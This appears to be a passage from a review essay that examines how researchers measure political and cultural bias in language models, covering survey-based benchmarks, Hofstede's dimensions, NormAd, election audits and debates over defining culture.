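The first figure leaves out the refusals, which are the main subject of the second. A chatbot could recommend a candidate in 3 of 1,000 conversations and choose the Democrat all 3 times, and both kinds of result would be correct. The refusals that Convovo recorded in the apps fit this reading. OpenAI adds instructions and other controls to its app that a developer using the API may not have.

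The Princeton result is the better guide for an ordinary voter who uses ChatGPT. Convovo's result matters more to anyone building a voting-advice tool on the API, because the tool might not refuse. It also reveals a tendency that isn't visible in the app, although Röttger and colleagues' objection to forced answers applies here too.

### What pairing assumes

With paired prompts, researchers can check whether a model treats two users unequally by comparing its replies to them. Unlike most of the other tests, this does not require surveying a reference population or deciding which position on healthcare is neutral.

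Somebody must still decide which two requests deserve equal treatment. This is easy when two parties disagree about how to fund healthcare, but harder when the evidence favours one side. If a model writes a strong essay arguing that vaccines prevent disease and a weak one arguing that they don't, a low score for even-handedness would penalise it for being accurate. The two federal principles, truth-seeking and neutrality, could conflict in the same way, since a crude reading of neutrality would forbid the unequal answer that truth-seeking requires.

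The choice of opposites also depends on the country. Phan and colleagues pair Islam with Christianity, coding Islam as left and Christianity as right. That reflects American politics, where liberals more often defend Muslims as a minority and many conservatives identify with Christianity. In Turkey or Indonesia, where most people are Muslim, Islam is more likely to be the conservative cause. A model that protects Islam from criticism would be scored as left-leaning under the American coding but could be scored as right-leaning under a Turkish one. Phan and colleagues accept that their topics and list of techniques would need adapting elsewhere. Anthropic likewise limits its results mainly to American debates. OpenAI reports early signs that its five kinds of bias are consistent across regions, but its detailed published results are for American English.

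Many countries have more than two major parties, and five parties already make ten possible pairs to compare. An audit before Spain's general election of November 2026 therefore counted party recommendations instead. *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (Catalan News, 2026) describes how researchers asked six AI assistants 61 questions, such as which party handles immigration best, in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque.

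Only 10.2% of the 1,464 answers directly recommended a party. Grok did so in 40.6% of its answers and ChatGPT in 14.3%, down from more than 43% in January, while Claude and Gemini did so in less than 1%. Grok strongly preferred one of two American parties but showed no clear equivalent preference in Spain, where it recommended the Socialists and the conservative People's Party about equally often, at around 20% each. The Socialists received 23.6% of all recommendations, more than any other party, but that doesn't show whether the assistants treated the parties unequally. Equal treatment could mean the same share for every party, a share in proportion to its votes, or a recommendation that follows from what the user cares about, and whether the same answers count as equal treatment depends on which definition is used.

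## Whether results on one set of questions carry over to others

A model's views on immigration or its choice of party can tell us about its culture only if they predict how it handles other things, such as work, family or manners. Researchers rarely check this. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind the usual practice of comparing a model's survey answers with those of people in different countries:

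- Stability: a model's cultural fit stays much the same when a researcher changes details of the test that shouldn't matter.
- Extrapolability: a model that fits a culture on a few issues will also fit it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a given culture would.

Using political bias as a proxy for culture depends mainly on extrapolability, but it also requires stability, because a result that changes with the answer format can't predict much else. The team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In most experiments, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero, so each model nearly always gave its most probable answer.

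### Reversing the order of the answers

For the stability test, Khan and colleagues took 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four-point answer scales and human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and asked for either the number or the full text of the answer. With answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format changes often had a larger effect.

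They calculated the size of each effect as

effect = |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|

where μ is the average answer under each format and w is that format's share of all the answers. With equal numbers of answers, both weights are 0.5, so the effect is half the difference between the averages. By this formula, an effect of 0.114 means that the average answer moved by 0.23. A model would have to move one step in the same direction on about two thirds of the questions to produce it, which is a lot for a change of format.

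### Hofstede's six dimensions

The next two experiments use a theory of culture by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who derived his first four dimensions from a survey of IBM employees around 1970. There are now six:

- power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal)
- individualism versus collectivism
- masculinity versus femininity (whether a society prizes competition and achievement or care and modesty)
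- uncertainty avoidance (how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity)
- long-term versus short-term orientation
- indulgence versus restraint (how freely people may enjoy themselves)

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) measures six cultural dimensions with four questions each. Many of the 24 questions concern an ideal job, such as how important it is to have a boss one can respect. Others cover thrift, free time, nerves and health. The question closest to politics is about pride in one's citizenship, so the questionnaire makes a useful contrast with the political tests.

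The manual's formula for power distance is

35 × (consulted − respect) + 25 × (afraid − two bosses) + constant

Each term in the formula is a sample's average answer, on a scale of 1 to 5, to a question about being consulted by one's boss, respecting the boss, being afraid to contradict the boss, or having two bosses. An average over a thousand people changes gradually. But if a model changes its single answer about being consulted from 2 to 3, its score jumps by 35 points, on a dimension where most countries score between 0 and 100.

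Geert Hofstede BV, which owns the questionnaire, doesn't recommend it for individuals. Its conditions-of-use page, *Values Survey Module*, restricts the questionnaire to comparing matched samples from at least two societies. According to the page, people can compute their personal scores, "but they do not reveal your culture". The same objection could be made to a single model's answers.

### Cover letters with opposite values

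Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in a hiring task. They had GPT-4o rewrite real cover letters in pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, using 100 letters for each dimension. The five models then rated the rewritten letters. The team varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each separately, the number of points on the scale, whether the models played a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant, and whether they had to give reasons.

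The table shows the effect of each change. An asterisk marks effects that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

| Dimension | Comparing or rating separately | Scale points | Role | Giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.07* | 0.29* | 0.18 |
| Indulgence | 0.17* | 0.09* | 0.06 | 0.49* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.05 | 0.07* | 0.37* | 0.77* |
| Masculinity | 0.08* | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.28* |
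| Power distance | 0.03 | 0.05* | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.10* | 0.04 | 0.34* | 0.30 |

Of the 24 effects, 13 have an asterisk, far more than chance would produce. The effect sizes are less certain, because the formula can't give more than 0.5 with equal groups and ratings from 0 to 1. The 0.77 must therefore come from another scale or from very unequal groups. Some of the changes are also substantive. A job applicant and a hiring manager may reasonably look for different things in a letter, and people also judge options differently when they compare two than when they rate each separately.

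### Leaving out some of the dimensions

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire as a typical person from each of its countries. A clustering program grouped countries with similar scores on all six dimensions. The team then regrouped the countries using every smaller set of dimensions and measured how well the groupings matched with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than chance. The team did the same with the human scores.

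When countries were grouped using only one or two dimensions, the match with the grouping based on all six was close to chance for both models and people. With most of the dimensions, the match rose above 0.8, partly because a grouping based on five dimensions shares most of its data with one based on all six. The low scores are more informative because they show that, even among people, we can infer little about whether two countries are similar overall from their similar attitudes to authority.

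This is weaker evidence against inferring culture from politics than it first appears. Hofstede chose dimensions that capture different things, so his theory predicts a weak link between them. Politics may be more closely tied to some parts of culture, especially religion and family. The experiment also didn't check whether a model that matches Japan on one dimension matches Japan on another, which is the assumption the team set out to test. Each country's answers came from only one model, so the groupings mix differences between countries with differences between models.

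### Answering for a country

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues prompted every model to answer the 180 opinion questions as a person from each of the 15 countries. They tried a prompt from earlier research and one that a program had optimised using half of the questions and their human answers. The average distance between models and countries was 6.14 times the average distance between countries with the earlier prompt, and 1.94 times with the optimised one. They conclude that people from another country represent a population better than a model told to imitate it.

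The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it compares their single answers with national averages. If 0.114 is the standard deviation between countries on a typical question, two countries typically differ by 0.114 × √2 = 0.16. A ratio of 1.94 then means that a model is about 0.31 away from a country. If 40% of a population choose the first of four answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the last, a randomly chosen citizen is typically 0.33 away from the national average. A model with the optimised prompt was therefore about as close to the national average as a randomly chosen citizen would be.

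By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 6.14 means a distance of 0.99, nearly the full length of the scale on every question, which is impossible if national averages are anywhere near the middle. Either 0.114 measures something else or there was a problem with the scoring, so the larger ratio deserves little weight. Newer models have also done better in other studies. In Liu and colleagues' test, naming the country brought GPT-5's answers closer to Chinese ones, though the match was still imperfect.

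### Adding a "no preference" option

Khan and colleagues' last experiment re-examines a widely discussed result from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who asked models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

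Khan and colleagues did not replicate Mazeika and colleagues' study exactly, because they averaged ratings instead of calculating how many lives in one country the model would trade for lives in another. But the extra option has a clear effect, and not only on GPT-4o. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends", and between 48 and 100% of each model's answers about stated preferences were one or the other.

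Forced choices still follow a pattern, though. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to some of the choices that seven newer models made between pairs of outcomes. On average, the ranking predicted 94% of the remaining choices, and 92% of those about policy. A model can behave like a person who thinks two candidates are equally good but always picks the younger one when told to choose. The Political Compass Test has no neutral option either, so part of a model's steady left-libertarian score may come from how it breaks ties.

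### Do newer models behave differently?

Nguyen and Ahmad's study provides a partial update because its twelve models included Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's noise exceeded the differences between models on only one of the ten questions on the Inglehart–Welzel map, compared with six for GPT-4o. But Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't measure Claude's random variation between runs, so its true noise may be higher. Claude's rating of homosexuality also changed under 25 of 29 other versions of the prompt, though usually by only about one point out of ten.

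*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for stability. The team gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible courses of action, each reflecting one end of an axis on the same map. The models' scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when the team changed the role, topic, language or temperature, but their order stayed broadly the same. As with the Political Compass Test, we can trust a comparison between two models under the same conditions more than either model's score. The experiment doesn't show that a model's place in this ranking predicts its place on a different subject.

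Khan and colleagues' use of temperature zero, at which a model always gives its most probable text, probably made their results look worse. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models' answers to World Values Survey questions with human averages. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering at temperature zero, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.188. When Libovický let its answers vary and averaged them, the difference fell to 0.022, comparable to the gap between two Western countries.

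### Country answers close to the middle

A model can also seem to fit a country without adapting to it. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu et al., 2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to five American and five Chinese models. Each model answered as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. Averaged over the models, all the countries' scores were close together and near the middle of almost every dimension, while the human scores were much further apart.

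India's scores are near the world average, so the models matched India best, although they had hardly adapted to it. To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues calculated

deviation ratio = country's distance from the world average / models' distance from the country

If a country is 10 points from the world average and the models are also 10 points from the country, the ratio is 1. A program that gave the world average for every country would have done equally well.

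| Country | Deviation ratio |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.99 |
| Germany | 1.13 |
| India | 1.02 |
| China | 0.87 |
| Turkey | 0.66 |
| Bangladesh | 0.59 |

The ratio was below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, so the world average was a better guide to those countries than the models were. The United States was the clear exception, and the Chinese models matched it even better than the American ones did.

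The exact ratios depend on constants that researchers choose for Hofstede's formulas. Changing a constant shifts every country's score equally, which changes the models' distance from the published scores but not the gaps between countries. The clustering is therefore the firmer finding. But the models may still be able to tell countries apart. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared models' internal representations of 43 countries and found that countries with similar representations tended to have similar World Values Survey answers, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.54.

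Liu and colleagues' similarity scores had the same problem. If a model's political answers and its answers about work or leisure both most resemble the same country's, that may be because the country is near the average on both.

### What "neutral" measures in NormAd

NormAd tests models on etiquette with 2,615 short stories linked to 75 countries. The model judges whether a character's behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The prompt gives a specific rule, a country with an abstract value, or only a country. Models do worse when the prompt gives less context, which seems to reflect a lack of cultural knowledge.

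*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak et al., 2026) examined how the test's designers made the 797 stories whose correct answer is "neither". The designers paired each story with a rule from a different group of cultures, so "neither" means that the rule doesn't apply. In one story, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about wearing neat clothes. If the prompt includes the rule, a careful reader can see that it is irrelevant. If the prompt names only the country, Peru, nothing indicates that the answer is "neither". GPT-5.6 answered "neither" when given the rule and "no" when given only the country.

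Singh and colleagues therefore split the task into two questions: whether the rule applies, and whether the behaviour follows it. They scored each with Youden's J, the share of positive cases a model identifies minus the share of negative cases it marks as positive. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. The table shows averages for seven models.

| Context in the prompt | Accuracy on the original test | "Neither" stories answered correctly | J, does the rule apply? | J, is the rule followed? |
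|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | 78% | 47% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Country and abstract value | 61% | 14% | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Country only | 55% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.53 |

When the prompt named only a country, the models still judged fairly well whether behaviour was acceptable, but they could hardly tell whether the hidden rule applied. Much of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from a question they had no way to answer from the prompt. NormAd reports no human results for this condition, so we can't tell how well people would do.

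Defining "neither" helped when the prompt included the rule, but it also made the models answer "neither" too often. Asking the two questions separately worked well for the two leading models, but the five small models still confused the questions. Even when the prompt included the rule, the small models called it irrelevant 38 percentage points more often when a character had broken it than when a character had followed it.

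The audit covers only one dataset, but labels in political tests can be ambiguous in a similar way. GPT-4o's "No preference" could mean that it values all lives equally or that it declines to rank them. A neutral essay in IssueBench can be a balanced argument or a plain description. If politically neutral models also gave more neutral answers about manners, the correlation might reflect a general tendency to choose the middle option rather than anything about culture.

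### Do a model's answers fit together as people's do?

People's answers to different questions are often correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in public life is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. If a model's answers followed the same patterns, researchers could infer some of them from others.

Libovický tested this by treating repeated conversations with a model as separate respondents. He calculated the correlation between each pair of answers, then measured how far the model's correlations were from a country's. This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries, but it was 1.62 for the Mistral model that closely matched American averages. The model came close to Americans on individual questions but combined the answers differently. Its answers were also more strongly correlated than people's, as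 if each simulated respondent followed a rigid ideology. The models were small, and repeated runs of one model are an imperfect substitute for a population.

Results partly carry over from one questionnaire to another when researchers compare different models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models' scores. A model's result on one questionnaire can therefore help predict its result on another. But the component may not match any trait or culture found among people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of the evidence on personality tests, reports that the groupings of questions found in human answers fit models' answers poorly.

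Consistent answers can also result from how the questions are worded. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models can identify what a question is meant to measure. A model may therefore answer questions about tradition consistently because it recognises the topic, yet show no such pattern in everyday tasks. Agreement between similar questionnaires is not enough to establish construct validity.

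### Testing the step from politics to culture

The closest existing test is *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026). It had 11 models write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured where the neutral texts fell between the two sides. Their position depended much more on the language than on the model. The paper then used World Values Survey answers for 11 of the topics to check whether this position matched the values of each language's speakers. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

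With only 16 languages, the test could easily have missed a real relationship. A single topic would have needed a correlation of about 0.67 to pass on its own. The comparison also matched politics with survey answers on the same topic, so even a strong result wouldn't have shown that politics predicts manners or family life.

A direct test would start with the World Values Survey, which asks people about both politics and other subjects. Researchers could measure how well respondents' political answers predict their other answers, within and between countries. If political answers are poor predictors for people, there is little reason to expect them to be good predictors for models.

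Researchers could give the same questions to several dozen models, with varied wording, several languages and separate options for "no preference" and "does not apply". They would use each model's political answers to predict which population it most resembles on other subjects. These predictions would have to be more accurate than always guessing the world average. They would also have to work for subjects that share no questions with politics, such as manners or obligations to relatives, because many comparisons already use abortion and religion to measure both politics and culture.

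Even a successful prediction could reflect some other difference between the models, such as their size. Feng and colleagues' method of training copies of one model on left-leaning and right-leaning text would help rule this out. If the copies gave different answers about politics but the same answers about guests, elders and gifts, a model's political position would be a poor proxy for the rest of its culture.

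## Problems that follow from leaving culture undefined

To find out whether a model's political answers predict the rest of its culture, a researcher must first decide what else that culture includes. The datasets and tests described so far reflect different decisions about this, most of them unstated.

| Dataset or test | Groups compared | Subject | Reference population | What a high score means |
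|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test | None | Economics and social values | None | The model gives answers that the publishers count as right-wing or authoritarian |
| OpinionQA | 60 American groups | American poll questions | Pew's American panel | The model's spread of answers is close to a group's |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Countries | Politics, values, current affairs | Survey respondents in 138 countries | The model's spread of answers is close to a country's |
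| Inglehart–Welzel map | Countries | Ten questions, including religion, abortion and trust | Respondents to two values surveys | The model gives secular or self-expressive answers |
| Parliamentary voting records | Parties | Motions in three parliaments | The parties' recorded votes | The model votes as a party did |
| Buyl and colleagues' political figures | Models and prompt languages | 3,991 well-known people | None | The model is relatively favourable to people with a certain tag |
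| CIVICS | Languages and countries | Statements on rights, welfare and immigration | None | The model agrees with the statements |
| IssueBench | None, except American voters on 20 issues | 212 political issues | Website volunteers, for those 20 issues | Most of the model's texts take the same side |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Two sides of American politics | Matched requests for help | None | Both sides get similar help |
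| Hofstede's questionnaire | Countries | Work, authority, leisure | Published country scores | The answers favour one end of a dimension, such as individualism |
| NormAd | 75 countries | Etiquette | None | The model's judgements match the designers' labels |

A model that chooses among the listed options at random lands, on average, at the centre of the Political Compass. In OpinionQA it comes closest to whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. It agrees with every party about half the time in the Dutch and Norwegian votes, and it judges about a third of the NormAd stories correctly. The same behaviour therefore looks like moderation on the Political Compass and ignorance on NormAd. Two researchers can both report "cultural bias" or "political bias" when the quantities they measured have no fixed relation to each other.

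### The case for proxies, and its condition

Adilazuarda and colleagues count the missing definition among several gaps in the 90 papers they surveyed. Language model researchers seldom refer to anthropology, and the survey found no studies of applications in use that identified which proxies matter to people from a particular culture. A test can show that a model's answers about benefit fraud differ from those of Indonesians, but not whether an Indonesian who uses the model to write job applications would ever notice the difference.

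The finding by Adilazuarda and colleagues that no paper defined culture is slightly too strong. Their chart includes *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022), which describes culture as the way of life that distinguishes one group of people from others. Adilazuarda and colleagues quote this definition as an example of a very general one. Their real complaint is that such definitions don't limit what researchers test, since a researcher could adopt this one and still test anything from recipes to tax policy.

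Yet the same team calls the use of proxies a "wholly sensible strategy", since a dataset about food or festivals is concrete and other researchers can check it. They similarly call the common practice of comparing one country with "the West" sociologically problematic, since the West contains as many different groups as anywhere else, but useful for showing that models represent other places poorly. They still ask researchers to state which facet of culture their data stand for and how their study fits into the wider research.

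Many researchers already admit the problem. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the self-reported limitations of 57 papers on culture. About 37% of the papers reported that their proxy was too narrow or too coarse, and 40% that they covered too few cultures. Papers usually report these limitations at the end, after describing their results as results about culture.

### Definitions on offer

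The anthropologist Clifford Geertz distinguished between thin and thick descriptions. In Adilazuarda and colleagues' summary, a thin description is an outsider's account of what a group of people believe or do, and a thick description adds how those people see the situation and explain their behaviour. A percentage from the World Values Survey is a thin description. It can show what share of people in a country want children to learn obedience, but not what parents there mean by obedience or when they would excuse a child from it.

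The survey team's example from language models is Hindi, where the right pronoun depends on the social situation. ChatGPT had learned only a simplified version of the conventions for choosing one. Thick descriptions are rare in digital text, and outsiders write much of what is online about less represented cultures. Thick descriptions are also hard to turn into a score, which is probably why nobody has built a political test on them.

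Hershcovich and colleagues break culture into four parts that a researcher could examine separately. Common ground is the knowledge that members of a culture can assume in one another, including how to tell a cup from a mug. Aboutness is what people care to talk about. Beer reviews, a standard test material, mean little where nobody drinks beer. Objectives and values are what people strive for. Linguistic form and style, which Adilazuarda and colleagues leave out of their summary, is how people express themselves. In Polish, for instance, a polite offer of help can be an imperative, where English speakers would expect a question.

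Nearly all the political tests in the table measure values. Researchers choose the topics in advance, so the tests can't show which topics a model would raise by itself. A model could answer every American poll question on guns as Norwegians would and still treat gun control as a central political issue, which it isn't in Norway. Adilazuarda and colleagues found no work on aboutness and say it's unclear how to test for it.

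*Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) defines culture as the "collective ideas, shared language, and social practices" that develop through interaction within a society. It sorts 127 publications into three branches. The ideational branch covers concepts, knowledge, values, norms and artefacts such as poems. The linguistic branch covers dialects and styles, and the social branch covers relationships, context, the purposes of communication and the characteristics of the people involved.

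Politics appears twice in this taxonomy. It comes under values as the subject of opinion surveys such as Pew's. A person's "political view" also comes under demographics, next to income and education, where it defines the group a model is compared with. Researchers can use the taxonomy to tell which of the two a study uses, but it doesn't settle whether Democrats and Republicans belong to different cultures or disagree within one culture.

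Zhou and colleagues think any list of contents misses the point. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, in which culture is something people do with one another. Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall, two linguists in this field, set out five principles in 2005:

- Emergence: identity comes about through interaction and doesn't exist fully formed beforehand.
- Positionality: a person has several identities at once, from nationality down to a role in one conversation.
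- Indexicality: words and habits point to social groups and gain meaning from doing so.
- Relationality: an identity has meaning only in relation to others.
- Partialness: every account of a culture is incomplete and depends on who gives it.

In one example, a Latina student in an American high school speaks Spanish to another, who tells her that her Spanish isn't good enough. The two belong to rival gangs, and the first is using Spanish to assert that she is Mexican. A survey would put both in the same ethnic category and miss that they are arguing about who belongs in it.

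Indexicality has a more direct consequence for language models. Americans in the Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop". Other Americans know this about them, and can keep associating the word with Midwesterners even after Midwesterners stop using it. Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers who collect statements about cultures from the web mainly learn the writers' stereotypes. This is consistent with the caricatures that Durmus and colleagues got when they asked a model to answer as a Russian would. But a stereotype can be accurate, and a model also learns from what Russians write about other subjects, so the argument applies less to a model's default answers than to its impersonations.

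### Twenty benchmarks through an anthropological lens

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 hand-picked benchmarks closely, instead of counting features across hundreds, and identifies four ways of framing culture. Culture as knowledge means facts to recall, such as foods and holidays. Culture as preference means shared attitudes, usually taken from surveys or annotators' judgements. Culture as dynamics means what people do in a particular situation, and culture as bias means the stereotypes a model might repeat. Most benchmarks use the first two.

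Most of the political tests in the table above either treat culture as preference or do not address it. None measures how a person's political views change depending on who they are with.

The review also identifies six design faults, and a table shows which benchmarks have each one. The table has 21 rows, although the paper refers to 20 benchmarks.

- Platform bias: the material comes from sites such as Reddit or Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, urban and male. Nearly every benchmark has this mark.
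- Nations as cultures: the designers assume that each country has one culture (6 benchmarks).
- Annotators as representatives: a few people's labels stand for a whole group (16).
- Moral simplification: a scale or a yes-or-no question replaces moral reasoning (7).
- Assumed consensus: the majority's answer becomes the correct one (6).
- Missing context: the question leaves out the history or situation that gives it meaning (4).

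The faults are real, but the review's marks are only a rough guide to which datasets have them. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise BBQ, a test of stereotypes, for a lack of context but don't mark it for that fault. NormAd isn't marked for treating nations as cultures, although it assigns its etiquette to 75 countries. CIVICS is marked for platform bias, although its statements come largely from governments, organisations and news agencies. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't report how they settled such cases, so their review is more useful as a checklist for designers than as evidence of how common each fault is.

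Its marks for CIVICS do identify two weaknesses that matter for political tests, the reliance on a few annotators and the true-or-false question.

### One country as one culture

The Inglehart–Welzel map shows each country as a single point, and the word "culture" suggests that the people represented by that point share more than nationality. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen give a counterexample from food, noting that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. A model asked for "the Chinese version" has to leave out either the northern or the southern one.

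*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports Political Compass scores in Urdu, Punjabi, Pashto, Sindhi and Balochi. These languages represent one culture if country is the demographic proxy and five if language is. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but a researcher who doesn't define culture has no reason to prefer one, so the number of cultures in the study depends on which data were available.

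Using national borders to separate cultures can also divide people too finely. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that the Nordic countries have a fairly homogeneous culture but speak several languages. If a model resembles Danes slightly more than Swedes, the difference may be too small to call cultural.

Studies sometimes use a country's official or news sources, rather than its population, to represent it. *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) takes the values of five nations from what it calls official media. The Chinese sources include the foreign ministry's website, *People's Daily* and Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Communist Party doctrine. The American ones are CNN and the *New York Times*, private companies that often criticise the government. So the benchmark compares a model with the state's positions for China but with those of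 two newsrooms for the United States.

### Language, country and ideology at the same time

In one comparison, Buyl and colleagues set Chinese models answering in Chinese against American models answering in English. The contrast is large because both the models' country of origin and the language change, as the team acknowledges. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) has a similar design. Two American and two Chinese models first answer in their "native" languages, and Hofstede's scores for the two countries serve as the baseline. The study later varies the language for individual models, which is necessary because the first comparison can't show whether a difference comes from the company, the language or the political system the company works under.

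Studies that separate prompt language from the model or its origin disagree about which matters more. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute 62% of the systematic variation in their models' neutral texts to language and 12% to the choice of model. Lim and Röttger found that language and country of origin had nearly equal effects on texts about disputes between China and the United States, while Pan and Xu found that origin mattered far more than language for refusals to discuss Chinese politics. The choice of topics probably explains much of the disagreement. Amayuelas and colleagues included topics such as public transport and healthcare, on which a developer's government seldom imposes a position, whereas Pan and Xu chose questions that Chinese regulation is likely to affect. Choice of model is also a broader factor than origin. The 12% covers every difference among 11 models, only two of them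 Chinese, so a strong effect of Chinese origin on a few topics would barely change it.

The 62% is a share of only the differences that remain when texts by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic are counted as one. Those differences make up 12% of the variation among individual texts, so language accounts for about 7% of the total. Most of the rest comes from changes in how the request was phrased.

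Even that 7% may partly be an effect of translation. All the models received the same translated phrases, and a phrase that sounds warmer in Thai than in English would push every model in the same direction. The models did share a pattern, with the average of ten predicting the eleventh's results at a correlation of 0.61. As a check, the team replaced one word of the request with a near-synonym, which moved the neutral texts by 0.16 on their scale, compared with 0.28 for a change of language. But a change of language replaces every phrase in the request, so the check can't rule out translation as a cause. The language effect isn't universal either, since *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that translating questions that set one country against another into Russian, French and Chinese changed the answers only marginally.

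Government influence can also be mistaken for culture. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that state media supply 7.8% of the web text in Belarusian. If a model's answers in Belarusian favour the government, it may have learned this from that text. A study that uses language as a proxy for culture would record those answers as Belarusian culture, although many Belarusians reject the government's views. State media can also influence models through English text. When the same project gave models state media articles to consult on territorial disputes, their answers moved towards the claims of the country concerned, and articles in English, written for foreigners, had the largest effect.

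### An American scale abroad

The Political Compass Test has no reference population, so its propositions and scoring are the same in every country. The study of Pakistani languages reports that models lean liberal on political topics such as LGBTQ rights, abortion, welfare and climate change, which are the issues that divide American parties. Pakistanis have fought for decades over the army's role in politics and the powers of the provinces, but the test has no propositions on either. A liberal score in Sindhi therefore describes a model's position on issues that Sindhi speakers may not be debating.

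If the scores reflected the cultures of each language's speakers, different studies should rank the languages similarly. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, answers in English were consistently the most left-libertarian, while those in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were closer to the centre or the right. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, English averaged −1.10 on a scale where zero is neutral, which is closer to neutral than Persian (−2.17), Arabic (−1.55) and Polish (−1.31). Noise, translation and the models' uneven language skills could all contribute to the disagreement.

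A left–right scale does not measure some political differences. Buyl and colleagues warned that models might differ in other ways, and the second axis of their map, which starts from criticism of China, supports this. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between those two kinds of government as a separate dimension of political bias. A model could be left-wing on taxes in every country, yet how it writes about elected and unelected rulers could vary greatly between languages.

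Researchers take demographic categories, as well as scales, from one culture and apply them to others. Adilazuarda and colleagues note that the demographic proxies in their survey follow Western debates about diversity. The proxies include gender and race but not caste, which matters more than race in much of Indian life.

An American scale still has some use abroad. It can show how an American liberal would judge a model's answers in Urdu, but not whether those answers are moderate in Pakistan.

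### One facet reported as the whole

Tao and colleagues' title uses the terms "cultural bias" and "cultural alignment", but the paper's evidence is ten survey questions. GPT-4o's answers were close to Finland's average, but they don't show whether the model knows how Finns behave as guests or what they find funny. Generalizing from ten answers to a culture requires the extrapolation that Khan and colleagues tested and found unreliable.

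Even within politics, a single summary score can hide differences between topics. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the language of the prompt explained 11.4% of the variation in texts about democracy and 2.8% in texts about renewable energy. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together on another, or in reverse order. The team had expected language to matter more for topics involving values than for technical ones, but the difference was small and not significant (8.1% against 7.1%). If which of two languages makes a model more conservative depends on the topic, a score from one set of topics is a poor basis for claims about their speakers' cultures.

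A high score may also reflect how typical a country is rather than how well the model fits its culture. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5, Aya 23 and DeepSeek-V3 didn't resemble any country more closely than the world average did.

Calling the score "culture" also changes what people want to do with it. If a gap between a model and a country's opinion on homosexuality is called cultural misalignment, it sounds like a fault to repair. Hershcovich and colleagues describe the resulting conflict for developers, who should respect the values of different cultures but also avoid reproducing attitudes that harm some members of those cultures. They offer no general solution and advise developers to work with people from the culture concerned. A narrower name, such as "distance from the national average on this question", would at least avoid suggesting that closing the gap is always an improvement.

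### Does the field need a definition?

Scientists in every field measure things through proxies, usually without defining those things first. Doctors estimate the risk of heart disease from blood pressure, and economists judge living standards by income. Adilazuarda and colleagues think a single definition of culture for all studies is virtually impossible. Anthropologists haven't agreed on one in more than a century, so it would be odd to require one from computer scientists. Zhou and colleagues report that some anthropologists have given up the concept because it makes groups look more uniform and more foreign than they are. Bagheri Nezhad accepts proxies as "partial windows" on a larger whole.

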